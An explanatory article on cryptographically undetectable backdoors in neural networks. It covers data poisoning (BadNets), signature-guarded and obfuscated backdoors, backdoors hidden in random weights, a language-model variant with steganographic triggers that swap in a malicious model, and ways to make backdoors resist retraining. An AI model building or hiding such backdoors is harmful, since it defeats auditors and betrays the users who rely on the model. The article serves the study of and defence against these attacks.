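# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of inspecting neural networks

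## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden property that lets someone with secret knowledge change the network's behaviour on inputs of their choosing. The trigger is the input that activates the backdoor, or the change that turns an ordinary input into one that does. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Security researchers have studied backdoors since the late 2010s, mostly by planting them and then trying to find them, and for several years new methods of hiding them and new methods of detecting them repeatedly overtook each other. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that, for certain networks, no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even if the test reads every number in the model. Their theorem uses a precise definition of "undetectable" from cryptography, which differs from the everyday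 meaning.

### A backdoor made from poisoned data

A neural network computes in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. An image classifier takes in pixel brightnesses, produces a score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. Training means adjusting the weights, over many labelled examples, until the scores match the labels. Nobody chooses the millions or billions of weights individually, so a buyer who opens the file finds a very long list of numbers with no explanation.

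The classic way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training examples. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the genuine images, and gave the copies a false label. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the resulting networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the genuine images. On images with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The same method made a road-sign network label about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified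 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who checks such a network on held-out images will accept it, because those images contain no triggers. One alternative is to look inside the network for the backdoor's pathway, meaning the units, weights and directions of activation through which a trigger reaches the output. Gu and colleagues did this for one of their road-sign networks by comparing the average activations in a late layer on clean images and on images with the trigger. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present. To strengthen the attack, they multiplied the weights feeding those units by 20 before retraining the network's last layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 74.9% to 68.3%, which shows that the network's output depended on those units.

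The search takes more work in a language model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of models whose makers deliberately trained in a harmless backdoor that switches the output from English to French or German after a sequence of three Latin words. They used activation patching on the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on text with a fake trigger, replaced a single head's activation with its average value under the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the foreign continuation became. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text, which suggests that the trigger largely used components the model already used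 for those languages. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that many individual features of the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model separate triggered text from control text almost perfectly, but that how well a feature does this is a poor guide to whether it changes the output.

All of these researchers already knew the trigger, so they knew which inputs to compare. An auditor who receives a model from a stranger has no triggered inputs to average over or patch from, and the model may not contain a backdoor.

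### The bank and its contractor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the auditor's problem with a bank loan. A bank hires a contractor, called Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on records it has withheld from Snoogle. This check is easy and reliable, so Snoogle can hardly lie about accuracy.

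But the check covers typical customers and provides little evidence about rare inputs. Snoogle can build the classifier so that a tiny change to any customer's application, for instance in the last few digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants which digits to alter. Each altered application looks ordinary to a loan officer. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether Snoogle can build the classifier so that no test the bank could run would detect the backdoor.

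### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Their definition uses three procedures. For simplicity, let the classifier's two possible outputs be +1 (approve) and −1 (refuse).

- Train is the honest procedure. It takes examples from the bank's data and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor takes examples from the same data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, the secret information needed to produce triggers.
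- Activate takes an input x and the backdoor key, and returns an input x′ that lies within a fixed small distance of x and receives the opposite label: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. In the story, Train is what the bank ordered, Backdoor is what Snoogle ran, and Activate is the profile-cleaning service. All three must run in reasonable time, and all depend on a number n, called the security parameter. Increasing n makes the problem larger and the backdoor better hidden.

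The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the data, the classifiers Backdoor produces are indistinguishable from those Train produces. The auditor gets a classifier from one of the two and has to guess which, without the key or an example of a triggered input. The definition therefore covers only static detection, which means deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all. It does not guarantee that Snoogle's triggers will go unrecognised when a customer submits one.

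If Train reliably yields accurate classifiers, an undetectable Backdoor must do so too, since otherwise the auditor could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy. Triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data for the same reason. Undetectability also makes it harder to verify that a classifier has no adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a classifier go wrong even without a planted backdoor. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, then there is a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no practical test can tell it from a perfectly robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this conclusion for any robust training method, including those not yet devised.

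### Advantage, and what 0.1 would mean to an auditor

"Indistinguishable" needs a measure. A distinguisher is any procedure that receives a model and outputs a guess, "clean" or "backdoored". Its advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

advantage = | Pr[it outputs "backdoored" on a model from Backdoor] − Pr[it outputs "backdoored" on a model from Train] |

A distinguisher with an advantage of 0 does no better than chance, and one with an advantage of 1 is always right. When clean and backdoored models are equally common, the advantage is twice the amount by which the distinguisher's accuracy exceeds 50%, so an advantage of 0.1 means being right 55% of the time. Boneh and Shoup (2017) state this relation for security tests in general in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*.

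Suppose an auditor has 1,000 models, 500 of them backdoored, and a detector that flags 55% of the backdoored models and 45% of the clean ones. The detector flags 275 backdoored models and 225 clean ones, so it classifies 550 models correctly, compared with about 500 for random guessing. If only 10 of the 1,000 models have backdoors, which is closer to what an auditor would hope to face, it flags five or six of those and roughly 446 clean models. Only about one flag in eighty is then correct, which is too few for a bank to act on.

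An advantage of 0.1 can still expose backdoors, though. A detector that flags 10% of backdoored models and never flags a clean one has this advantage, and every model it flags is certain to be backdoored. Small advantages also add up over many models. Suppose that Snoogle delivers 400 separately trained classifiers, either all clean or all backdoored. A detector that flags 45% of clean models and 55% of backdoored ones would flag about 180 if they are clean and 220 if they are backdoored, typically give or take about 10. Judging the classifiers backdoored when it flags more than 200 would be correct nearly 98% of the time.

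For this reason cryptographers require the advantage to be negligible, meaning smaller than 1 over any fixed power of n once n is large enough. The function 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. An attacker cannot turn a negligible advantage into a large one with any feasible number of repetitions. Similarly, a procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Both definitions describe what happens as n grows and don't determine what happens at any particular size. Boneh and Shoup warn that such definitions capture the intuition "only very crudely". Their informal picture of the strongest attacker worth considering is 10,000 computers running for ten years.

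Even with unlimited computing power, a distinguisher's advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two populations of models. This distance is half the sum, over all possible models, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to each model. In a simple example with only three possible networks, Train produces A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and Backdoor produces them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1. The best possible test calls C backdoored and everything else clean. It flags 30% of the models from Backdoor and 20% of those from Train, which is an advantage of exactly 0.1. For real networks, the sum runs over an enormous number of possible weight settings, and an efficient test may fall far short of the maximum.

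### Black-box, white-box and statistical undetectability

The three versions of undetectability differ in what the distinguisher receives and how much computing it may use.

| Version | What the distinguisher receives | Computing allowed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs on inputs of its choice | Polynomial time | Advantage is negligible |
| White-box | The full model, with every weight | Polynomial time | Advantage is negligible |
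| Statistical | The full model, with every weight | Unlimited | Total variation distance shrinks towards zero |

White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model on any input. The converse is false. For example, if a contractor adds a separate module that checks inputs for a secret digital signature, the backdoor can be undetectable through queries but obvious to anyone who reads the model file.

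Even black-box undetectability is a much stronger requirement than passing a validation test. The bright-pixel backdoor of 2017 passed validation easily, but it is not black-box undetectable. An auditor could find it in seconds by taking a few test images of each digit, brightening each of the 784 pixels in the 28-by-28 grid in turn, and looking for one that flips the label nearly every time. A black-box undetectable backdoor has to withstand every efficient strategy of this sort, including those designed by someone who knows exactly how the backdoor works and lacks only the key.

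The statistical version comes from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). It puts no limit on the auditor's computing power, but it is not strictly the strongest of the three definitions, because it requires the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks only to shrink towards zero as the network grows, not to be negligible. In the paper's construction, this distance shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of first-layer outputs to inputs, and a simple, efficient test achieves an advantage close to it. At a ratio of 1 to 10,000, that advantage is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Unlimited computing therefore gives the auditor almost nothing beyond what the efficient test provides, but even that test's slight advantage is more than white-box undetectability, taken strictly, would allow.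 The key also produces a distant input with almost the same output, rather than a nearby input with the opposite label.

### How a proof can cover every detector

No one can try every possible detector, so cryptographers use a hardness assumption and a reduction to prove theorems about all of them.

A hardness assumption is the claim that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. A typical one concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. Given a description of a lattice, it seems very difficult even to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Nobody has proved this, but researchers believe it because long efforts to find a fast method have failed. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this assumption.

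A reduction then shows that any detector for the backdoor would also solve the hard problem. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the contractor follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The contractor replaces truly random numbers with numbers that contain a hidden pattern, which is the backdoor key. Under the hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones with more than a negligible advantage.

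Suppose somebody has built an efficient detector with an advantage of 0.1. They could use it to test whether a batch of numbers is random or patterned by training a network with the batch as the source of randomness, running the detector on the finished network, and reporting its output. The network comes from exactly the population that Train produces if the numbers are truly random, and from exactly the population that Backdoor produces if they are patterned. The test therefore tells patterned numbers from random ones with an advantage of 0.1 as well. It is also efficient, because both the training and the detector are. By assumption, no such test exists, so the detector cannot exist either.

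The argument applies to any detector that runs in polynomial time, whether it is a statistical test on the weights, a map of the network's pathways, or a method not yet invented. This generality separates the result from the earlier contest between people who hide backdoors and people who look for them. The proof depends on the lattice problem having no efficient algorithm. The reduction also requires the contractor's random numbers to go into the final network in a way that leaves the key working. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for networks with a single hidden layer, where the random weights stay as they were drawn and training adjusts only the output layer.

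### Undetectable compared with what?

Every version of the definition requires backdoored models to be indistinguishable from a particular population of clean models, called the reference distribution. A single network therefore can't be classified as detectable or undetectable without specifying Train, the training algorithm that produces the clean models.

The choice of which networks to compare against matters in practice. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two kinds of client. One has no expertise, hands over its data and accepts whatever network comes back. The other specifies the architecture and training procedure, lacks only the computing power, and examines the delivered weights closely. The second client can compare the delivered network with those its procedure would normally produce, but this comparison fails if the contractor's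 backdoor is white-box undetectable. The first client never said what an ordinary network would look like, so an odd-looking component proves little.

An unusual reference distribution can also make the guarantee much weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to a 2024 construction that hides backdoors by scrambling programs, because its clean models must also contain scrambled circuits. A backdoored model may be impossible to distinguish from those clean models yet easy to spot among networks trained in the usual way.

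For backdoors that come from poisoned data, the natural comparison is with the same architecture trained on clean examples, and no reduction shows that poisoned models are hard to distinguish from clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning probably fails to meet their definition, because spectral defences can detect the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave. Their theorem establishes what a contractor with cryptographic skill can do, but leaves open how well hidden a backdoor is when ordinary training produces it.

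### Three responses

Researchers have drawn three different lessons from these results. The first is that inspection has hard limits. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding outside trainers to account, and conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues describe "a fundamental power asymmetry between model trainers and model users". The second, more hopeful lesson comes from researchers who analyse the backdoors that training produces. Lasnier and colleagues argue that if a trigger has to work through heads whose ordinary function is already known, monitoring those heads could expose it. They look forward to "principled, interpretability-driven defenses", but leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way as the harmless one they studied.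 The third lesson is that defence should not depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues also take this view, calling for methods that neutralise a backdoor without first establishing that it exists. Co-author Or Zamir, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared this to hand sanitizer, which cleans your hands whether or not you know they are dirty.

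## Backdoors guarded by signatures and hidden by obfuscation

The case that inspection has hard limits rests on explicit constructions, the simplest of which works on any finished classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues place a small circuit beside the classifier to check part of each input for a secret pattern. If the pattern is present, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with one the attacker has chosen; otherwise, the answer goes through unchanged. Adding the circuit requires no training data or retraining. How well the backdoor is hidden depends on the kind of pattern, and the first kind they consider is too weak.

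### A checksum as the guard

The weak version uses a checksum, a short summary of the input that the circuit compares with a stored value. The circuit treats each input number as a 1 if it is zero or positive and as a 0 if it is negative. The contractor splits the input numbers into n groups and draws one secret random bit for each group. A group matches if it contains an odd number of 1s and its secret bit is 1, or an even number of 1s and its secret bit is 0. If all n groups match, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with the sign of one input number that the contractor picked in advance. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

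Suppose the signs of six input numbers, in three groups of two, are written as the bits 11, 01 and 10, and the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1. The first group has an even number of 1s and the second an odd number, so neither matches its secret bit. Flipping one sign in each of those two groups gives 01, 00 and 10, which passes. In general, anyone who knows the secret can turn any input into a trigger by flipping the signs of at most n numbers, plus one more to choose the answer. Any circuit of logic gates can be rebuilt from a neural network's threshold units, so the delivered file is still a neural network.

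Someone who does not know the secret has almost no chance of passing the check. Each of the n groups matches by luck half the time, so an input passes with probability 1/2ⁿ. For a 128-bit check, this is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a billion computers each sent the model a billion random queries a second for a year, the chance that even one query passed would be about 1 in 11 trillion. Failed queries hardly help, because each rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible secrets.

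The checksum therefore hides the backdoor from a tester who can only query the model, but not from one who can read the weights, because the circuit has to contain the secret bits to compare anything with them. Anyone who reads those bits can use the backdoor as freely as the contractor can. Using the backdoor also leaks the secret. Every triggered input has the same n parities, so someone who knows the groups learns the whole secret from one example. Someone who doesn't know the groups can collect roughly as many varied examples as there are input numbers and solve for the pattern with linear algebra.

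### What a digital signature adds

A digital signature lets anyone check where a message came from, while only one party can sign. Phones use signatures to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- Generate produces a pair of keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key.
- Sign takes a message and the signing key and returns a signature, which is a string of bits.
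- Verify takes a message, a signature and the verification key, and accepts or rejects.

The signature scheme must be secure against a polynomial-time attacker that knows the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages as its running time allows. Such an attacker must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it was not given.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with Verify. They divide the input into three parts: w, which holds nearly all of the content, a single bit y, and a string σ as long as a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

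h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify accepts σ as a signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The signing key is the backdoor key, and the contractor keeps it. To get a loan approved, the contractor sets y to 0, signs the application together with that bit, and writes the signature into the places reserved for σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The network contains only the verification key, which cannot be used for signing.

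The input needs enough unimportant detail to hold a signature. Ed25519, a common scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which would take up about 154 decimal digits. The pixel values of even a small photograph have room for that, but a bank form with five fields doesn't.

### Why no efficient tester can find a difference

The models h and h̃ give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature. A tester can therefore gain an advantage in guessing which model it has only by submitting an input that contains a valid signature.

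A tester that could distinguish the backdoored model from the original by querying it could be used to forge a signature. Someone with only the verification key could build the backdoored model, run the tester on it, and apply Verify to each query. The first query that passes would contain a forged signature. The tester's advantage therefore cannot exceed the probability of a successful forgery, which is negligible if the signature scheme is secure, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training procedure.

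The same argument also shows that even a tester with the full model file cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Reading the weights reveals the verification key, but signatures are hard to forge even for someone who has that key.

These conclusions hold only if the signature scheme is secure. The theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists, meaning a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, since that is enough for secure schemes to exist. Bogdanov and colleagues call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. But a contractor has to pick a particular scheme, and particular schemes sometimes fail. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, recounts how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The weakness cut the work of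 recovering the secret key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the US standards process. If a contractor had guarded a backdoor with that version, anyone who read the model file could now work out the signing key and make triggers.

The established lattice-based standard ML-DSA is in a better position. Anthropic released papers in late November 2026 that included a new quantum attack on it, but *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack poses no immediate threat.

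### Why customers cannot copy the trigger

The contractor in the loan story sells altered applications, so its customers see triggered inputs. If the backdoor used the checksum, a few customers could compare their purchases and set up a rival service. Signatures prevent this, because a customer can resubmit the application they bought, but changing the name or the income makes the signature invalid.

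Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the model, but the first can also request triggered versions of many inputs of its choice. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the first may not reuse a triggered input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if the attacker with examples can do no better than some attacker without them, apart from a negligible difference. The definition has to be comparative because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which an attacker may find without using the backdoor.

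The proof shows that the examples don't help the attacker. A valid signature that the attacker had not received would be a forgery, so with overwhelming probability its new pair contains none. The attacker must then have found a natural weakness of the original classifier. An attacker without examples can find the same kind of weakness by generating its own signing and verification keys, putting the verification key into the model, and running the first attacker on this altered copy. The second attacker holds the signing key, so it can supply all the triggered examples the first one requests. The resulting pair contains no valid signature under either key, so it also works on the original model.

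### Further training leaves the circuit alone

A client who cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it by training the network a little more. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the error would change if each weight alone moved slightly, then adjusts each weight in proportion. It leaves a weight unchanged if moving that weight slightly would not affect the error.

The weights of the checking circuit are usually of this kind. On an input without a valid signature, the circuit outputs "no". If its last unit outputs zero for every negative sum, as many standard units do, a slight change to one weight leaves the answer at "no". The client cannot make an input with a valid signature, so none of its training data causes the circuit to change.

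Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network that outputs 0 or 1 can be converted into one that computes the same function and that gradient descent cannot change. The new network consists of three identical copies of the original side by side, plus one output unit that takes a majority vote. It is about three times the size of the original and has one more layer. Changing a single weight in one of the copies can change only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit's weights can also shift slightly without effect. The unit fires when the three votes add up to at least 1.5, but the copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3 and any threshold between those values gives the same result. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever measure of error is used.

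Gradient descent considers one weight at a time, and the theorem behind this protection does not cover a client who deletes or alters many weights together. A network that never responds to training would also make most clients suspicious. The signature backdoor is less conspicuous because the classifier next to the frozen circuit still trains normally.

### The signature backdoor on real image classifiers

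*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements this backdoor for ResNet-18, a standard image network. The attacker hides a short message and its signature in the last binary digit of pixel values at fixed positions, a change invisible to the eye. A verifier running alongside the network extracts both from each image and, if the signature is valid, moves the network's highest score to a wrong label.

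| Test images | Clean accuracy | Signature in the wrong pixels | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so 0.80% means that the verifier was making the network choose wrong answers. A single misplaced pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from activating, so the trigger is fragile. The experiment assumes that the attacker's image reaches the model unprocessed.

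The experiment also shows how much space and time the signature requires. An Ed25519 signature fits into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into the ImageNet images. For those images, decoding the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary run of ResNet-18. The verifier must extract a signature before checking it, so any image, triggered or not, may face this delay, and a client who times the model might notice. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's outputs, not its running time.

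Ngo and colleagues also use the same verifier for honest purposes. In one example, a network's owner secretly assigns new labels to 100 images and signs each one. The network always gives those labels when the images come with their valid signatures, so the owner can prove that a stolen copy is theirs.

### Seeing the mechanism without finding the trigger

Anyone who opens the model file can find the circuit that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it in their basic construction. They showed that the verification step of some lattice-based signatures fits into four layers, so it need not make a deep network deeper. They expected such a circuit to look more like ordinary trained weights, but could not prove that it would be indistinguishable from them.

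An auditor who finds the backdoor's mechanism can reject the model, or make it safe, without finding the trigger. The circuit's wiring shows which input numbers it reads, and *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) points out that overwriting those numbers with random values before each use disables the backdoor. But the auditor still cannot produce an input that triggers the backdoor, so an evaluation that relies on provoking bad outputs will pass the model, even if the evaluator has all the weights. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extends this to language models, with backdoors that an evaluator cannot trigger even with full access to the weights, but that are "not completely undetectable" to someone who reads the weights.

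### Hiding the circuit

The contractor also has to disguise the circuit from anyone who can read the weights. The obvious tool is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but can't be understood by reading it. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the form with the best theoretical foundation, applies to circuits of logic gates. The rewritten circuit gives the same output as the original on every input, and if two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. For instance, "A and B, or A and C" computes the same function as "A, and either B or C". Once both are padded to the same size and obfuscated, nobody can efficiently work out which formula the programmer started from.

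The second promise applies only to circuits that agree on every input. A clean model and a backdoored one disagree on triggered inputs, so the promise does not cover this pair, however rare those inputs are. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged the guarantees of obfuscation too weak to give white-box undetectability.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around this problem. They assume that honest contractors obfuscate their models too, for instance to protect trade secrets. The dishonest contractor works through five steps, and the honest one does the same but leaves out the third:

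1. Train a neural network in any way.
2. Convert it into a circuit of logic gates, rounding each input number to a fixed number of binary digits.
3. Add a hidden check that can override the output.
4. Obfuscate the circuit.
5. Convert the result back into a neural network.

The hidden check reads the last few binary digits of the input numbers. Changing only the digits after the eighth moves each number by at most 1/256 of its range. An input must pass both parts of the check. One part verifies a signature on the leading digits, as before. The other is a password test based on a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. With a 128-bit seed, the output has 256 bits. The contractor picks a secret seed, runs the generator on it, and stores only the output, r, in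 the circuit. An input passes the password test if the generator turns the string in its last digits into r.

The generator makes the proof of undetectability possible, as explained below. With the generator alone, the backdoor would be easy to copy, because one triggered input reveals the seed. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable by tying each trigger to a particular input.

### The proof in two steps

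The proof compares the clean model with the backdoored one by way of a third model that nobody would ever deliver.

| Model, before obfuscation | The number r in the check | Can any input pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | There is no check | No |
| In-between | 256 truly random bits | Almost certainly not |
| Backdoored | The generator's output on the secret seed | Yes, with the seed and a valid signature |

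The first step goes from the clean model to the in-between one. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the generator can produce at most a 1/2¹²⁸ fraction of them, and a truly random r is almost certainly not one it can produce. In that case no seed produces r, so the check never passes and the override never runs. The in-between circuit therefore computes the same function as the clean one on every input, so indistinguishability obfuscation ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

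The second step goes from the in-between model to the backdoored one, which has the same design and differs only in where r came from. Anyone could put a string of unknown origin into the check as r, so a detector that told the two models apart could also tell the generator's output from truly random bits. The generator's security rules this out.

A detector's advantage in distinguishing clean models from backdoored ones is at most the sum of its advantages in the two steps. An overall advantage of 0.1 would therefore require an advantage of at least 0.05 in one of the steps, but both allow only a negligible one. Converting the circuit back into a neural network cannot help the detector, because the conversion is the same efficient procedure in both cases.

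Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator instead of a logical formula. Undetectability needs a problem that stays hard when the instance is drawn at random, and a secure pseudorandom generator supplies one. With a formula, the contractor would put a satisfiable one into the circuit and let any input that satisfies it open the backdoor, while honest models would contain an unsatisfiable one. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is hard, but that only means that no efficient algorithm solves every case. For any particular satisfiable formula, there is a trivial detector with a solution built in.

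### Language models

Text has no last digits to alter, so extending the backdoor to language models requires another way to hide bits in the input. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which conceals one message inside another. They assume one procedure that hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, and a second that reads the bits out. They illustrate this with a dictionary of common typing errors, in which the correct spelling of a word stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1.

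The delivered model contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. It extracts the hidden bits from each prompt and applies the password test. If the bits are the secret seed, the malicious model generates the reply; otherwise the honest one does. The proof of white-box undetectability still applies, but this version loses non-replicability because it drops the signature. Anyone who sees one triggered prompt and knows how to read the hidden bits has the password. The typing-error scheme is also clumsy, since a 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words in the prompt, with about half of them misspelt.

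### The price of obfuscating every model

The weak point of this result is that its reference distribution consists of obfuscated clean models, and few networks in use today are obfuscated. Goldwasser and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2022 to an earlier construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose obfuscated models do not look like anything natural training produces.

Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest developers have good reasons to obfuscate. Released weights can expose a company's methods and parts of its training data, and software companies have long shipped machine code while keeping the readable source private. If obfuscated networks became normal, a bank could no longer treat obfuscation as a warning sign, and the theorem would apply in full. This is a sound argument about a possible future, but accepting it means making a significant concession. Obfuscation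 is meant to make a model's workings unintelligible, so an auditor who studies pathways would have little to work with even in a clean obfuscated model.

The definition of obfuscation covers only circuits of equal size, so honest developers would also have to pad their models with idle gates to match the size of backdoored ones. For a language model, the padding would have to be as large as a second language model.

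The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Cryptographers have shown that indistinguishability obfuscation exists under well-founded assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the backdoors built on it as "concretely inefficient" and far from practical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also calls the technique impractical. Even the last step, converting the circuit into a neural network, adds a lot of computation. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, while rounding a number to binary digits involves sudden jumps. To get around the jumps, the converted network takes an input of n numbers, evaluates the whole circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted versions of it, and takes the median of the results. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input numbers, so the network needs 6,145 copies of a circuit that obfuscation has already enlarged.

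Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether weaker cryptographic tools, or the cruder obfuscation that software companies use, could produce a working version. Until one of these is shown to work, a client can avoid the backdoors the theorem describes by refusing obfuscated models. Against such a client, a contractor who wants white-box undetectability has to hide the backdoor in weights that an ordinary training procedure could have produced.

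## Backdoors hidden in a network's random weights

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues built two white-box undetectable backdoors. Both hide in a layer of random weights that training never adjusts. Even a cryptographic proof that the contractor ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out such a backdoor, unless the client also had a trusted source of random numbers.

### What Random Fourier Features compute

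The more developed construction targets Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It is a fast approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by measuring its similarity to known examples. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a list gᵢ of random weights, one for each of the d input numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. It also has a random offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. On an input x, the unit computes

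φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which is the sum of each weight times the matching input number. ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ works like a number of turns around a circle. Only the fraction of a turn matters, so 0.1, 1.1 and 7.1 turns all give the same cosine.

The network multiplies each φᵢ(x) by an output weight wᵢ, adds the results, and returns +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Training sets only the output weights. The construction works with any method of setting them, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

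### Turning every cosine by half a turn

The backdoor key is a secret list of numbers, ω, the same length as an input. The contractor draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, the contractor adds ω to the input. This shifts the angle inside each hidden unit's cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, and the extra half turn reverses the cosine's sign.

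Suppose a loan application puts one unit at 0.10 turns and another at 0.30. Their outputs are 0.81 and −0.31, and with output weights of 1 the sum is 0.50, so the network approves the loan. If ω adds 3.5 turns to the first unit and −1.5 to the second, moving them to 3.60 and −1.20 turns, their outputs become −0.81 and 0.31. The sum is then −0.50, so the network denies the loan.

The network applies the same formula to every input, whether or not it contains the trigger, so it has no checking circuit like the one in the signature backdoor. An auditor who looks for an odd component finds only a layer of weights that was supposed to be random.

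In practice ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is only close to a half-integer, and the contractor keeps the error below a chosen tolerance. Across m units, these errors can shift the sum by roughly √m times the tolerance. The label is certain to flip only if the original sum was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves the sum for every input at least a minimum distance from zero, and the contractor chooses a tolerance small enough to keep the shift below that distance.

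### Gaussian pancakes

The contractor's weight vectors fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of ω and look like ordinary Gaussian vectors in every perpendicular direction. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If ω has length γ, the layers are 1/γ apart.

The contractor hides the layers in a small random subset of the input numbers, so the trigger changes only those numbers. The contractor draws all the other weights honestly. A key with k nonzero entries has length 2√k. For example, with 10,000 inputs and k = 100, the trigger changes 100 input numbers and has length 20. The layers are 0.05 apart, and about 40 of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre.

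Anyone who knows ω can see the layers by projecting the weights onto its direction. But a guess at that direction that is off by three degrees blurs each projection by about the distance between neighboring layers, which hides them. In 100 dimensions, nearly all guesses are off by far more than that.

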